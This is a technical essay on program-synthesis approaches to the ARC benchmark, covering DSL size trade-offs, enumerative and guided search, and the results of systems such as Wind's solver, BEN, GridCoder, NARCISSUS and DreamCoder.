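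They conclude that ARC is "DSL-open", meaning that it has no ready-made language that can represent its puzzles intuitively, and they call the DSL a "single point of failure" for systems that depend on one. The later success of LeGris and colleagues with ARC-DSL weakens this argument if the question is only whether programs exist. The point about intuitive representation largely stands, since Hodel needed six lines to express what a person can say in one phrase, "fill in the holes".

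### The price of a larger vocabulary

A designer can close that gap by adding a primitive. The language of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues includes `holes`, which returns every area of background that does not reach the edge. A program can then solve the puzzle in three calls that find the holes, recolour them and paste them back.

Each addition also makes the search larger for every puzzle, including those that don't need it. As a simplified example, suppose that any primitive can follow any other and that there are no other choices to make. A language with 160 primitives then has 160^18 programs of 18 calls, or about 5 × 10^39. Adding one primitive increases this number by only 12%, but if the new primitive saves one call on a particular puzzle, the number of programs of the required length is 144 times smaller than before.

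Adding primitives to cover more puzzles also makes the search larger. Doubling the language to 320 primitives multiplies the number of 18-call programs by 2^18, or about 262,000. A puzzle that needed 18 calls becomes easier to solve only if the new primitives shorten its program by at least three calls. In a real language, types rule out most combinations, while the choice of inputs for each call adds many others, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, the number of programs grows much faster with their length than with the number of primitives, which is why designers are willing to add primitives to shorten programs. The winner of the 2020 competition, for example, used 142 transformations in chains of at most four, according to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024).

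In the extreme case, a designer could add one primitive for every public puzzle. A one-step program would then solve each of these puzzles, but the language would be no more useful for hidden puzzles than before. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) makes the related point that each added primitive is knowledge the designer supplies, and that by Chollet's measure a system that needs more of this knowledge is less intelligent.

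A sensible designer therefore adds only operations that are likely to be useful again. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues wrote operations for a concept only if it appeared in at least three training puzzles. But Chollet deliberately made his puzzles different from one another, so some hidden puzzles will probably depend on a concept that appears once or never in the public ones. Even if the language can express such a puzzle's rule, the program is likely to be long.

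## How enumerative and tree search work, and where they stop

Even when a language can express a puzzle's rule, a computer still has to find the right program. The second premise of the argument is that it can do this with a practical amount of computing. Condratov (2026), in *Efficient learning through programmatic representations*, divides search methods into four families. Enumerative search generates candidate programs and tests each one. Deductive search works backwards from the output, as FlashFill does. Constraint-based search turns the problem into logical conditions for a general-purpose solver. Statistical search uses probabilities, often from a learned model, to decide what to try first. The best ARC solvers of 2020 were enumerative and relied on testing many programs quickly.

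### Three ways to go through the programs

Bottom-up enumeration builds each program from its first step. When every primitive turns one grid into another, as in the toy language, the procedure is short:

```
level = [ the original input grids ]
for depth = 1, 2, 3, ... up to the limit:
    next_level = [ ]
    for each entry in level:
        for each primitive:
            apply the primitive to every grid in the entry
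            if the training grids now equal the training outputs:
                save this program as a candidate
            put the new grids in next_level
    level = next_level
```

Each entry holds one grid for every input, including the test input. To test `largest → recolour(red) → mirror`, for example, the computer applies `mirror` to the stored result of the first two steps, so it never reruns a program from the beginning. It finishes each depth before starting the next, so it finds the shortest fitting programs first. For the toy puzzle, no program fits at depth one or two. At depth three, 12 of the 2,744 programs fit, because the three steps work in any of six orders and with either `largest` or `tallest`.

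Top-down enumeration starts from the program's last step. It needs a grammar, a set of rules for what may fill each blank in an unfinished program. In the toy language, a blank marked GRID can become the input or an operation with one or more new blanks inside it, such as `mirror(GRID)` or `recolour(COLOUR, GRID)`. A blank marked COLOUR can become any of the nine colours.

```
queue = [ GRID ]
until the queue is empty:
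    take the first outline from the queue
    if it has no blanks left:
        run it, and save it if it reproduces every training output
    otherwise:
        for each rule that can fill its first blank:
            fill the blank
            if the outline is within the depth limit, add it to the queue
```

The right program develops from `GRID` to `mirror(GRID)`, then to `mirror(recolour(red, GRID))`, and so on until the input fills the innermost blank. The computer can't run an unfinished outline, but it can sometimes reject one. The toy puzzle's outputs contain red, and `recolour(green, GRID)` can't produce red whatever fills the blank, so the computer can reject every program whose last step is `recolour(green)` at once. It can also reject `crop(GRID)`, because both outputs have an empty bottom row and a cropped grid can't.

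Best-first tree search doesn't go level by level. It gives each partial result a score for how promising it looks, and always extends the one with the best score:

```
open = [ the original input grids ]
while time remains:
    remove the entry with the best score from open
    for each primitive:
        apply the primitive to every grid in the entry
        if the training grids now equal the training outputs:
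            save this program as a candidate
        give the new grids a score and put them in open
```

With a perfect score, this method would solve the toy puzzle after extending three entries, running 3 × 14 = 42 programs. But it can spend all its time deep in a useless branch if the score is bad, where an orderly search would reach that branch much later.

### Why matching cells are a poor guide

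An obvious score is the number of cells that already match the training outputs. The toy puzzle has 40 output cells, and the score behaves very differently depending on the order of the steps:

| Order of steps | At the start | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `largest`, `recolour(red)`, `mirror` | 23 | 24 | 24 | 40 |
| `mirror`, `recolour(red)`, `largest` | 23 | 29 | 37 | 40 |

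With the second order, the score rises at every step, and a best-first search would go straight to the answer. The first two of the three correct steps in the first order raise the score by only one cell. An empty, entirely black grid would score 32, which is higher than the score of a program one step from finished.

The toy puzzle has a good order, but many real puzzles have none. In the green outline example from Hodel's language, the unchanged input already matches 19 of the 20 cells, so doing nothing looks almost perfect. The first five lines of the solver produce objects, tests and a set of cells, none of which is a grid that can be compared with the output. A checkerboard shows the opposite problem. Mirroring one with an even number of columns swaps the two colours everywhere, so a grid that is one `mirror` away from the answer matches no cells, while a grid of a single colour matches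 half of them. And if the output has a different size from the input, it isn't clear which cells to compare.

Scoring partial programs can work well in other domains. *A Divide, Align & Conquer Strategy For Program Synthesis* (Witt, Dumančić and colleagues, 2023) tested several systems on 130 text-editing tasks, many from Excel forums. One was Brute, a best-first search that scores a partial program by how close its output is to the target. Brute's running time did not grow exponentially with program length, whereas the search did for a version that checked only whether the output was correct. Such a score suits text because deleting one unwanted character usually brings the output closer to the target.

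Results on grids are weaker. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021) describes an entrant in the 2020 contest who used an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm keeps the better programs of each generation and varies and recombines them, so it also needs some measure of partial success. The entry solved 3% of the hidden puzzles. ARGA, which uses best-first search over its networks of objects, solved 45 of the 400 training puzzles when Witt and colleagues gave it two minutes for each. These systems also used different languages, so the weaker results can't be attributed entirely to their measures of partial success.

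### Typing and merging

Two ways of shrinking the search work in almost any language. The first is to use types, which stop the search from combining primitives that don't fit together. Suppose a language has twelve primitives: four that split a grid into a set of objects, four that pick one object from a set, and four that turn an object back into a grid. A search that ignored types would try 12³ = 1,728 three-step chains, but only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of them make sense. With six steps, it would try about three million chains, of which 4,096 make sense. In the toy language, where everything takes and returns a grid, types rule out almost nothing.

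The search can also save work by merging programs that give the same outputs. If two programs turn the inputs into identical grids, their outputs will stay identical when the same steps are added to both, so the search needs to extend only one. Bottom-up enumeration can do this if it keeps a list of every result it has seen and puts new grids in the next level only if they are not on the list. Top-down enumeration can't merge unfinished outlines this way, because they have no outputs yet.

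For the toy puzzle, the 2,954 programs of up to three steps produce only 126 different results on the two training inputs. Most of the operations can be reordered without changing the result, and a second `mirror` undoes the first. After five steps, the search has found all 200 results that the language can produce from these inputs, so longer programs, including more than seven million six-step ones, add no new results.

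However, `largest` and `tallest` give the same grids on the training inputs, so the search would keep one and discard the other before running them on the test input, where their results differ. A solver can avoid this by also comparing results on the test input, which it has from the start. The programs of up to three steps then produce 181 different results instead of 126, and the two rules stay separate. Any program the search now discards would have given the same answer as one it keeps.

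Merging saves so much here because programs in the toy language can produce only a few distinct results. A language with more colours, positions and ways of choosing objects can produce far more, so merging would save less.

### How fast the number of programs grows

The winner of the 2020 contest used 142 transformations. If each takes one input and any of them can follow any other, the number of chains is 142 multiplied by itself once for every step. Witt and colleagues ran the winning solver on a desktop computer, and it tested about 1.3 million programs per puzzle in an average of 35 seconds, or roughly 37,000 a second. At that speed, and without merging, an exhaustive search would take this long:

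| Depth | Number of chains | Time to run them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,164 | half a second |
| 3 | 2.9 million | 77 seconds |
| 4 | 407 million | 3 hours |
| 5 | 58 billion | 18 days |
| 6 | 8.2 trillion | 7 years |

These times are for a single puzzle. Entrants in the 2024 contest had 12 hours for 100 puzzles, or about seven minutes each. In seven minutes, a search at this speed would try 16 million chains, which would easily finish depth three and cover about 4% of depth four.

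Functions of several arguments make the growth worse. Suppose the language also has a primitive that lays one grid over another, and the search can apply it to any two grids made so far. After two steps there are 20,307 grids, counting the untouched input, so this primitive adds 412 million combinations, slightly more than the number of chains of depth four. A primitive that took three grids would add more than eight trillion.

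In a language such as Hodel's, functions commonly take several arguments. His `fill` takes a grid, a colour and a set of cells, and the program has to compute the set of cells first. Types rule out most combinations of arguments. Merging helps more than it does with chains, because halving the number of stored grids cuts the number of possible pairs to a quarter. But the number of possible arguments still grows as the search produces more values.

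### The 2020 contest and Wind's system

The first public ARC contest ran in spring 2020 on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. It offered $20,000 in prizes, and entrants had three guesses at each of 100 hidden puzzles. According to Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, participants discussed decision trees, genetic algorithms, vision models and cellular automata, among other ideas. None of these worked without changes, because people had to code the necessary knowledge by hand, and many entrants wrote their own DSLs. No deep-learning entry in the 2020 contest scored above 1%, according to Chollet and colleagues' report on the 2024 contest.

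Johan Wind, who competed as "icecuber", won with 20.6%. His program searches by brute force for a chain of hand-written grid transformations that reproduces the training outputs. Ferré counts 142 transformations and Witt and colleagues count 42, which is compatible if Ferré's figure counts every setting of a function separately, as the toy language counts nine `recolour` moves. Neumann and Pintér, in *Solving ARC with non-procedural program induction*, put the transformations at about 7,000 lines of code and report that Wind credited his success partly to having more and faster transformations than his rivals. He wrote them in C++, which suits fast programs. Ferré quotes him as doubting that the system brought general AI any closer.

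In the contest, Wind combined runs at several depths to make the best use of the time. Witt and colleagues ran his solver only at depth four on the 400 public training puzzles, with a two-minute limit per puzzle. It solved 186 of them, or 46.5%. The average of 1.3 million candidates per puzzle is about 0.3% of the 407 million possible chains, and even a run that used the full two minutes would have tested only about 1% of them. So the solver can't have run every four-step chain one by one. Merging probably explains part of the difference, and the time limit may explain some of the rest.

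Two things may explain why the solver did so much better on the training puzzles than on the hidden ones: the training puzzles are easier, and Wind could look at them while he wrote his transformations. Some of his 42 functions serve only one or a few puzzles. One makes objects fall to the bottom of the grid, and another finds the shortest path between two points. A third cuts a grid into pieces and picks the best piece, presumably so that the search could do both in one step. When Witt and colleagues removed the functions that had no counterpart in their own language of basic geometric operations, leaving 30, the share of training puzzles solved fell from 47% to less than 25%.

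They conclude that much of the solver's performance came from the developer rather than from better search. The experiment supports this, but they matched the functions by hand, and a different matching might have given a smaller fall.

The Visual Imagery Reasoning Language (VIMRL) shows a similar drop on new puzzles. Its system also searches exhaustively, but the language includes some "high-level" operations that run a whole algorithm in one step, which made the programs shorter. Neumann and Pintér report that its best run solved 104 of the 400 training puzzles (26%) but only 26 puzzles in the public evaluation set (6.5%).

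### How far better search moves the limit

None of these limits is fixed. Faster computers, better ways to discard useless programs, and searching from both ends can all extend the search. But as the table shows, the work grows quickly with each step. With 142 transformations, each extra step multiplies the work by 142, so a machine a thousand times faster can search only about 1.4 steps further in the same time.

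The same growth in the number of programs also limits pruning. Condratov describes BART, a system that rules out programs based on how they are written, without running them. It removes up to 99% of the programs, a hundredfold reduction. With Wind's transformations, a reduction of that size would extend the search by a little less than one step.

In Condratov's own experiment, the search compared each object in the input with its counterpart in the output and removed primitives that seemed useless for that pair. For example, it dropped recolouring if the two objects had the same colour, and moving if they were in the same place. This reduced the average number of programs tested by 77%, but it solved no new training puzzles, and the total solved fell from 31 to 30.

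Rules like these can also remove a step that a longer program needs. Condratov's version drops scaling when both objects have the same height and width, but a program might trim an object and then enlarge it to its original size. The baseline was also weak. It was a reimplementation of Witt and colleagues' solver, BEN, and solved about a third as many puzzles as they reported for BEN itself.

Searching from both ends could in principle save much more. One search goes forward from the input, another goes backward from the output, and they stop when they meet. If every transformation had exactly one inverse, a chain of four steps would need two searches of depth two, or about 40,000 programs instead of 407 million. The effort that now covers depth four would cover nearly depth eight. But many grid operations, such as `largest` and `recolour`, have no single inverse. Neumann and Pintér mention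 one attempt, a neural-guided search in both directions that solved 14 of 18 puzzles. The puzzles were all chosen because they involve symmetry, and symmetry operations are among the easiest to undo.

BEN instead divides one deep search into several shallow ones. It first splits each grid into objects. Then it matches input objects with output objects, favouring pairs that play a similar role in the two grids. Finally, it searches for a short program for each pair and works out when each program applies. If yellow squares become red and everything else stays the same, BEN finds "recolour red" and "leave alone" separately, and attaches the condition "is yellow" to "recolour red".

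BEN also avoids searching for values that it can read off. When it tries to recolour an object, it takes the colour from the matching output object instead of trying all the colours. When it tries to enlarge one, it calculates the factor from the two sizes. Witt and colleagues compared it with the two earlier solvers on the 400 training puzzles:

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Programs tested per puzzle | Average time |
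|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's | 186 | 1,293,492 | 35 seconds |
| ARGA | 45 | 12,412 | 20 seconds |
| BEN | 90 | 3,311 | 23 seconds |

BEN solved about half as many puzzles as Wind's solver with roughly 0.3% as many programs. It had 11 primitives and did about as well as Wind's solver did when cut to 30 functions. BEN also solved some puzzles that the full version of Wind's solver missed, amounting to 8% of all 400. One of them requires swapping eight pairs of colours. A single program for this would have depth eight, far beyond exhaustive search, but BEN found the swaps in eight searches of depth one.

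BEN's advantage is smaller in the time column. It was written in Python, which is much slower than C++, and it also spends time on splitting and matching. Its search remained shallow. When Witt and colleagues limited it to three steps per object instead of four, it solved 25% more puzzles within 30 seconds and only 3% fewer within two minutes.

This method depends on each object changing independently of the others. BEN fails on a puzzle in which objects fall to the bottom of the grid, because the lowest have to move first and the others then land on top of them. Witt and colleagues attribute this failure to missing primitives and control flow. A deeper search would not help, because no program for a single object could express the rule.

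Neumann and Pintér went further in the same direction. They describe every object by seven properties, including shape, position, width and colours. For each property of an output object, their system lists all the expressions that would give the right value and picks the one that recurs most often across the examples. No expression uses the result of another, so search time grows linearly with program length rather than exponentially. The system took 0.48 seconds per training puzzle and 1.67 seconds per public evaluation puzzle. It solved 41 training puzzles, 10 evaluation puzzles and none of the hidden ones. They attribute these results to the small number of operations in their language and expect that adding more would help. But a program whose parts never build on each other can't express a rule made of successive steps, and those are the rules that make search slow.

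By 2024, a brute-force entry by Agnis Liukis had reached 40% on the hidden set, about twice Wind's score. Chollet and colleagues credit progress after 2020 mainly to better DSLs. Some of the progress may also have come from familiarity with the test, because all four contests up to 2024 used the same 100 hidden puzzles. Entrants had received around 10,000 scores on them and could learn a little from each about what worked.

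### What the pooled entries solved

The best single entry of 2020 solved a fifth of the hidden puzzles, but the teams between them solved 49%. Chollet and colleagues say that all of these teams used some form of brute-force program search, and therefore describe 49% as technically achievable with such methods in 2020.

The pooled figure is generous because it counts a puzzle as solved if any team's guesses include the right grid, whereas a single system would have had to pick that grid from everyone's guesses. The figure is still useful as evidence about what search can find. The teams were all searching within limited time, yet together they solved more than twice as many puzzles as the best team did alone. Many puzzles must have had a short program in somebody's language but not in Wind's.

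Putting all the primitives into one language would not have been an easy way to get these gains. Merging two languages of 142 transformations each gives 6.5 billion chains of depth four, eight times as many as the two separate languages have in total. Searching them separately takes less computation, but it can't find a program that combines steps from both languages.

Chollet and colleagues concluded that if brute force could solve nearly half of the benchmark's puzzles, those puzzles rewarded computing power and were a weak test of efficient reasoning. They made resistance to brute force one of the goals of ARC-AGI-2, which they had begun work on in late 2021. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes this as removing or redesigning puzzles that were too easy for such searches.

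The new puzzles have larger grids, more objects and more ideas per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe several ways the puzzles combine rules. In one example, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and place each one in the hole that matches its shape. In another, each new object's position depends on the position of the previous one, so the solver can't place the last object without placing all the others first. Other puzzles have a rule whose effect depends on something else in the grid, or symbols whose meaning the solver must work out from the examples.

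The growth table shows why this is a problem. Take two rules of three steps each, in a language of 142 transformations. If the examples showed each rule's effect separately, a solver could find both by running fewer than six million chains, which takes under three minutes. If they show only the combined result, the solver has to find a single chain of six steps, which takes seven years. A person who notices the frame first can deal with it and then think about the objects, but a blind search gets no signal that a chain is partly right. Puzzles that repeat a step until some condition holds are harder still, because the number of steps changes from grid to grid and no fixed chain fits them all.

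Wind's solver scored 17.0% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on that of ARC-AGI-2 in tests from May 2025. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise. The makers had designed the new puzzles to defeat this kind of brute-force program, which partly explains the result. Other kinds of systems also did much worse on ARC-AGI-2. In the same tests, a version of OpenAI's o3 fell from 53% to 3%, and the system that won the 2024 contest, which relies on a language model, fell from 56% to 2.5%.

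## Using learned models to guide the search and extend the language

Wind's solver treated all 142 of its transformations alike. A learned model can instead estimate which of them suit the puzzle at hand. Suppose a solver builds each program by drawing one primitive at a time, and the model gives the right next primitive a probability of *p*. A program of depth *d* then comes out right with probability *p^d*, so the solver needs 1/*p^d* attempts on average:

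| Chance of the right next primitive | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 142 (a blind guess) | 2.9 million | 8.2 trillion | 3 × 10^21 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 10 billion |
| 0.25 | 64 | 4,096 | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |

A model that picks the right step only a quarter of the time therefore reduces a seven-year search at depth six to about 4,000 attempts. The reduction grows with depth because each extra step multiplies the work by 4 instead of 142.

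Each guided attempt takes longer than a blind one because the computer has to run the model. If the model takes a hundredth of a second to predict each step, drawing 4,096 six-step programs takes about four minutes. In that time, Wind's solver could test nine million chains, about a millionth of all chains of depth six.

The table also assumes that *p* is the same at every step. If five steps have a probability of 0.25 and the sixth has 0.001, the average number of attempts rises from 4,096 to about a million. If any step has a probability of zero, the solver never finds the program.

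Under the formula, the two ways to make the search easier while keeping a hand-built language are to raise *p* with a better guide and to lower *d* with larger primitives.

### Why the guide fails on unfamiliar puzzles

A guiding model learns its probabilities from puzzles with known programs, most of which a computer has to generate. In effect, it learns how often each primitive occurs with certain patterns in the grids. If the training puzzles never combine two steps, the model learns to give that combination a probability close to zero.

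Ouellette describes a puzzle solved by GridCoder, which uses a neural network to predict programs. The puzzle's output is four copies of the input side by side, with the first and third mirrored. The network gave a probability of at least 99% to every step that sets up the row of four, because its training data included many such rows. It gave lower probabilities to the correct version of the grid in each position: 17%, 43%, 33% and 31%. Multiplied together, all these probabilities give the correct program about a 1 in 140 chance, which is high enough for the search to find it quickly. GridCoder failed on a similar puzzle with five copies because no training puzzle had five copies in a row.

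More training does not solve this problem. Ouellette found that it made GridCoder faster on puzzles it could already solve, but a sequence missing from the training data kept a probability near zero. Giving every primitive a small minimum probability would allow the search to find such sequences, but would also make the search much larger. With a minimum of 0.001, each unexpected step multiplies the number of attempts by 1,000.

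### Predicting which primitives the program contains

The simplest kind of guide predicts which primitives a program contains and ignores their order. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) presents one for programs that process lists of integers. Suppose a program turns the list `-3 4 -5 2` into `-12 -20`. The output numbers are all negative, multiples of four and in descending order, which suggests that the program keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by four, sorts them and reverses the list.

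DeepCoder's neural network learns such clues from automatically generated programs and assigns a probability to each of the language's 34 functions. The search first tries every program it can build from the few most probable functions. If none fits, it adds the next most probable function and starts again. In a simplified count, 34 functions allow 45 million programs of five steps, while the ten most probable allow only 100,000. The search eventually includes every function, so a wrong prediction delays the solution but doesn't rule it out.

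Balog and colleagues tested this on 500 new programs of three steps. Without the network, a search that tried functions in order of their overall frequency needed 861 milliseconds per task to solve 60% of them. With the network it needed 27 milliseconds, 32 times faster. Solving the easiest 20% was 62 times faster. The network also sped up the search for five-step programs after training only on four-step ones.

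However, these speedups let the search reach only slightly longer programs. The number of possible programs grew from about two million at three steps to ten billion at five, or roughly 70-fold per step, so a 62-fold speedup allows about one more step.

The conditions were also favourable because each task had five examples with numbers as large as 256, and Balog and colleagues think such examples are more informative than typical ones. They also trained a network to write the whole program, but it was competitive only for programs of one or two steps.

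### Predicting the next step

Knowing which primitives a program contains does not determine their order. To find the order, execution-guided synthesis runs the unfinished program and gives the intermediate result to the model, which predicts the next step. After two correct steps, the model only has to solve what remains, which may resemble a puzzle from its training data even if the whole puzzle does not.

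In *Neural-guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning*, Alford, Gandhi and colleagues (2021) let the model search from both the input and the output. At each step it can apply an operation to grids it already has, or work backward from the output by undoing one, as FlashFill does with text. Some operations can be undone only with extra information. For example, if the last step put two grids side by side, the output and the left-hand grid together determine the right-hand one. They trained the model on randomly generated programs, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded solutions and penalized invalid operations.

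This is the system mentioned earlier that solved 14 of 18 symmetry puzzles from ARC. A version that searched only forwards also solved 14, so the experiment gives no evidence that searching backwards helps on ARC.

Two-way search worked much better than forward search on a puzzle in which the player starts from two and reaches a target number by repeatedly doubling or adding one. When the target is large, the starting number gives no clue about which move to make first. Working backwards is easier, because an odd target must have come from adding one and an even target can always be halved. Alford and colleagues gave the model targets of up to five million. The two-way version solved all the new ones, while the forward-only version failed. Backward steps raised *p* to nearly 1 here because both operations are easy to undo, which isn't true of many grid operations.

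In a third test, the model had to combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. At depth four, the two-way version succeeded 85% of the time and the forward-only version 67%. But it also led by 95% to 87% at depth one, which Alford and colleagues call suspicious because working in both directions should give no advantage on a single step.

GridCoder also predicts each step from the ones before it, but it never runs the unfinished program. It calls its network only a few times per puzzle, averages the predictions for each position in the program, and lists complete programs from most to least probable. This treats the choice at each position as independent of the others, which saves many calls to the network. A version without this simplification solved slightly fewer puzzles in the same time.

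Ouellette compared several methods using a language of 74 primitives. Only 29 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 had a solution in this language. With 15 minutes per puzzle, the methods solved this many of the 29:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GridCoder | 23 |
| Tree search with the same network | 20 |
| Step-by-step search, scored by matching cells | 13 |
| Step-by-step search, scored by a learned measure of similarity | 11 |
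| The network's first prediction, without search | 4 |

Search made a large difference, since the network alone solved only four. The learned similarity measure is close to Chollet's 2024 suggestion of a map on which related grids lie near each other. Ouellette trained it to estimate how many transformations separate two grids, but it did slightly worse than counting matching cells. One reason may be that the training distances were often too long. For example, a random chain of three quarter-turns counted as three steps, although a single rotation gives the same result.

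Adding primitives for detecting and selecting objects raised GridCoder's score to 33 of the 400 public puzzles, and it solved 1% of the hidden ones. Search time per puzzle grew more slowly than the number of primitives, so the learned model could still guide the search in a larger language. New combinations of primitives were a bigger obstacle. Ouellette tested GridCoder on ten puzzles whose structure never appeared in the training data, such as filtering out the largest object and then rotating the grid, and it solved one.

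Ouellette then estimated the performance of an execution-guided version by restarting the search from grids that unfinished solutions had produced. This made eight of the ten puzzles solvable. The estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the time a solver would spend trying the wrong intermediate grids. Still, it suggests that a learned model can guide the search to a new combination when each part resembles its training data.

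### Fitting a grammar to a language model's guesses

A large language model (LLM) has learned from far more material than a guide trained on generated puzzles, but hand-built languages are rare in that material. Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Free LLM Approximation for Guiding Program Synthesis*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for ten programs for one ARC puzzle, and none was entirely correct. Wrong programs can still be useful, because if most of them recolour objects according to their neighbours, the right program probably does too.

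The HYSYNTH system collects programs that an LLM guesses for a task and counts how often each grammar rule of the language occurs in them. It gives each rule a score, lower for more common rules, and a bottom-up search then tries programs in order of total score. Asking the LLM at every step would take a lot of computation and undermine bottom-up search, which saves time by building each piece once and reusing it in many programs. An LLM's prediction depends on everything written so far, so each reuse of a piece would need a new prediction.

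Barke and colleagues tested HYSYNTH on 299 tasks that involved grids, text or tables of numbers. It solved 58% of them, compared with 40% for the search without guidance and 6% for the LLM without search.

The frequency counts have two weaknesses. They ignore where in the program a rule belongs, and a rule that no guess contains becomes so expensive that the search may never use it. Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026), in *NARCISSUS*, describe a successor that addresses both. It first repairs the guesses, replacing any part that breaks the grammar with a blank. When the search then has to choose a rule for an open position, it adds up three scores:

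- The first compares the position with the same position in the guesses. If eight guesses match the program along the path to this position and six of them continue with `mfilter`, then `mfilter` scores 6/8.
- The second is the share of all guesses that contain the rule or fragment anywhere, so that a useful piece counts even if the guesses put it in the wrong place.
- The third favours programs about as long as the guesses, and adds a constant so that no rule ever scores zero.

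On 100 ARC puzzles, using Hodel's language and a limit of five minutes or one million programs per puzzle, the results were as follows:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Search without guidance | 4 |
| Search guided by frequency counts, two versions | 10 and 12 |
| The LLM's guesses that obey the grammar, without search | 13 |
| NARCISSUS | 40 |

Hinnerichs and colleagues count a task as solved when a program reproduces the given examples. Their figures therefore measure fit to the training examples, and the share of correct answers on test inputs may be lower. The gain over unguided search is still large.

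The constant was useful on 587 tasks in which a program manipulates binary numbers. The LLM's guesses solved only about 1% of them. Unguided search solved 302, while the two searches guided by frequency counts solved 102 and 57, so bad guidance was much worse than none. NARCISSUS solved 350.

Such a search is more valuable when the LLM is weaker. Hinnerichs and colleagues used a relatively cheap model for ARC, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. LeGris and colleagues needed only five samples per puzzle from the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro to solve most of the evaluation puzzles in the same language. To write an 18-call program correctly once in five attempts, a model must get each call right about 91% of the time. With a model that accurate, a solver hardly needs to search. But if Gemini had seen solutions to these puzzles in training, its *p* would be lower on unfamiliar ones.

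### How DreamCoder extends its language

The other way to reduce 1/*p^d* is to shorten the program. A designer can do this by adding larger primitives, as with `holes`, but has to guess which ones will be useful. Library learning automates the choice by collecting pieces that recur in the programs it has found and adding them to the language.

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, combined library learning with a learned guide. They start from the observation that the difficulty of a search is roughly its breadth raised to the power of its depth. Here breadth means the number of likely choices at each step, or about 1/*p*. DreamCoder reduces both by repeating three phases:

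1. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve the training tasks, trying those that its neural network considers most probable first.
2. In the abstraction phase, it looks for pieces that the solutions have in common and turns the most useful ones into new primitives.
3. In the dreaming phase, it trains the network. Half the training material consists of solutions from the wake phase. For the other half, DreamCoder assembles random programs from its current language, runs them to create new tasks, and solves these tasks itself.

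Dreaming is necessary because the usual 100 to 200 tasks are far too few to train a neural network. The tasks invented during dreaming become richer as the language grows.

The abstraction phase follows the minimum description length principle, which prefers whatever makes the whole explanation shortest. DreamCoder looks for the library of primitives that minimizes

```
length of the library + total length of all solutions written with it
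```

Length is measured in bits, but this example counts steps for simplicity. Suppose ten solutions in the toy language contain `largest → crop`. Defining a new primitive, `grab`, for this pair adds two steps to the library and removes one from each of the ten solutions, a net saving of eight. If only two solutions contain the pair, the saving is zero and the new primitive isn't worth adding.

A learned primitive, like one that a person adds, shortens the search for puzzles that need it but lengthens the search for the others.

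Programs can share a pattern that isn't visible in their code. One program might double every number in a list and another might subtract one from every number, each with its own loop. To find the shared pattern, "do something to every element", DreamCoder rewrites both programs in equivalent ways until the same code appears in each. Ellis and colleagues mention a case with about 10^14 possible rewritings, which the system handles by storing their common parts only once.

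The learned primitives can build on one another. Given tasks on lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then to find the largest number, then the *n*th largest, and finally to sort the list. Its sorting program uses five function calls, and the search found it in less than ten minutes. Written in the original primitives, the same program uses 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

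In text editing, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 test problems before learning and 79.6% after practising on 128 other tasks, with ten minutes allowed per problem. In drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, the full system solved nearly all the new tasks, while versions lacking either the guide or library learning solved no more than 60%. Across all the domains, runs with deeper libraries tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.79).

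### Why the libraries stayed shallow on ARC

ARC looks like a natural application because its puzzles reuse simple ideas in new combinations. In their talk *Modular Learning and Reasoning on ARC*, Andrzej Banburski and Simon Alford (2021) pointed to one puzzle that requires cropping a grid, another that requires placing a grid next to itself, and a third that requires both. A system that learned the two operations from the first two puzzles could combine them to solve the third.

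Alford and colleagues gave DreamCoder five primitives and 36 ARC training puzzles about symmetry. It could stack grids vertically but not horizontally, and flip them top to bottom but not left to right. It solved 16 puzzles at first, then learned the missing horizontal operations from its own solutions. For example, it learned to place two grids side by side by flipping both across the diagonal, stacking them vertically and flipping the result back. By the end it had solved 22 puzzles.

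The system could not have reached the last puzzles it solved without these new operations, so the library made the search deeper. But any designer would have included a horizontal flip from the start. Banburski and Alford also said that progress levelled off after three rounds.

*Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* describes a larger attempt, which gave DreamCoder a new language of 77 primitives and an hour of processor time for each of the 800 public puzzles. It tested 3.1 billion programs in total:

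| | Training puzzles solved (of 400) | Evaluation puzzles solved (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder with the 77 primitives | 70 | 18 |
| Wind's solver | 209 | 160 |

Wind's second figure makes his system look better than it is, because he developed his language partly by solving 100 of the evaluation puzzles by hand. Even so, DreamCoder scored far lower on both sets.

A shorter experiment tested the guide and the library separately. Adding the guide almost doubled the number of training puzzles solved and cut the number of programs tested before a solution by a factor of about ten. In a language of 77 primitives, that reduction lets the search reach programs roughly half a step longer. Library learning added only a few puzzles, and the score sometimes fell in later rounds. DreamCoder gave its new primitives high probabilities because they were common in earlier solutions, then used them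 where simpler ones would have worked. Its programs became longer, and more of them fitted the training pairs but failed on the test input.

*Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* suggests one reason why the library helped so little. DreamCoder's list experiments began with very basic operations, which left many useful combinations to discover, whereas the 77 primitives already included operations such as filling holes and drawing lines between objects.

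The compression objective may also limit how much a learned library helps on ARC. It favors a new primitive only if several solutions share it, and Chollet made his puzzles different from one another. The system also learns only from puzzles it has already solved. Those have short programs, which contain few large pieces worth saving, so the library helps little with the harder puzzles that could have supplied better primitives. The list tasks progressed gradually from filtering to sorting, but ARC lacks many of the intermediate tasks.

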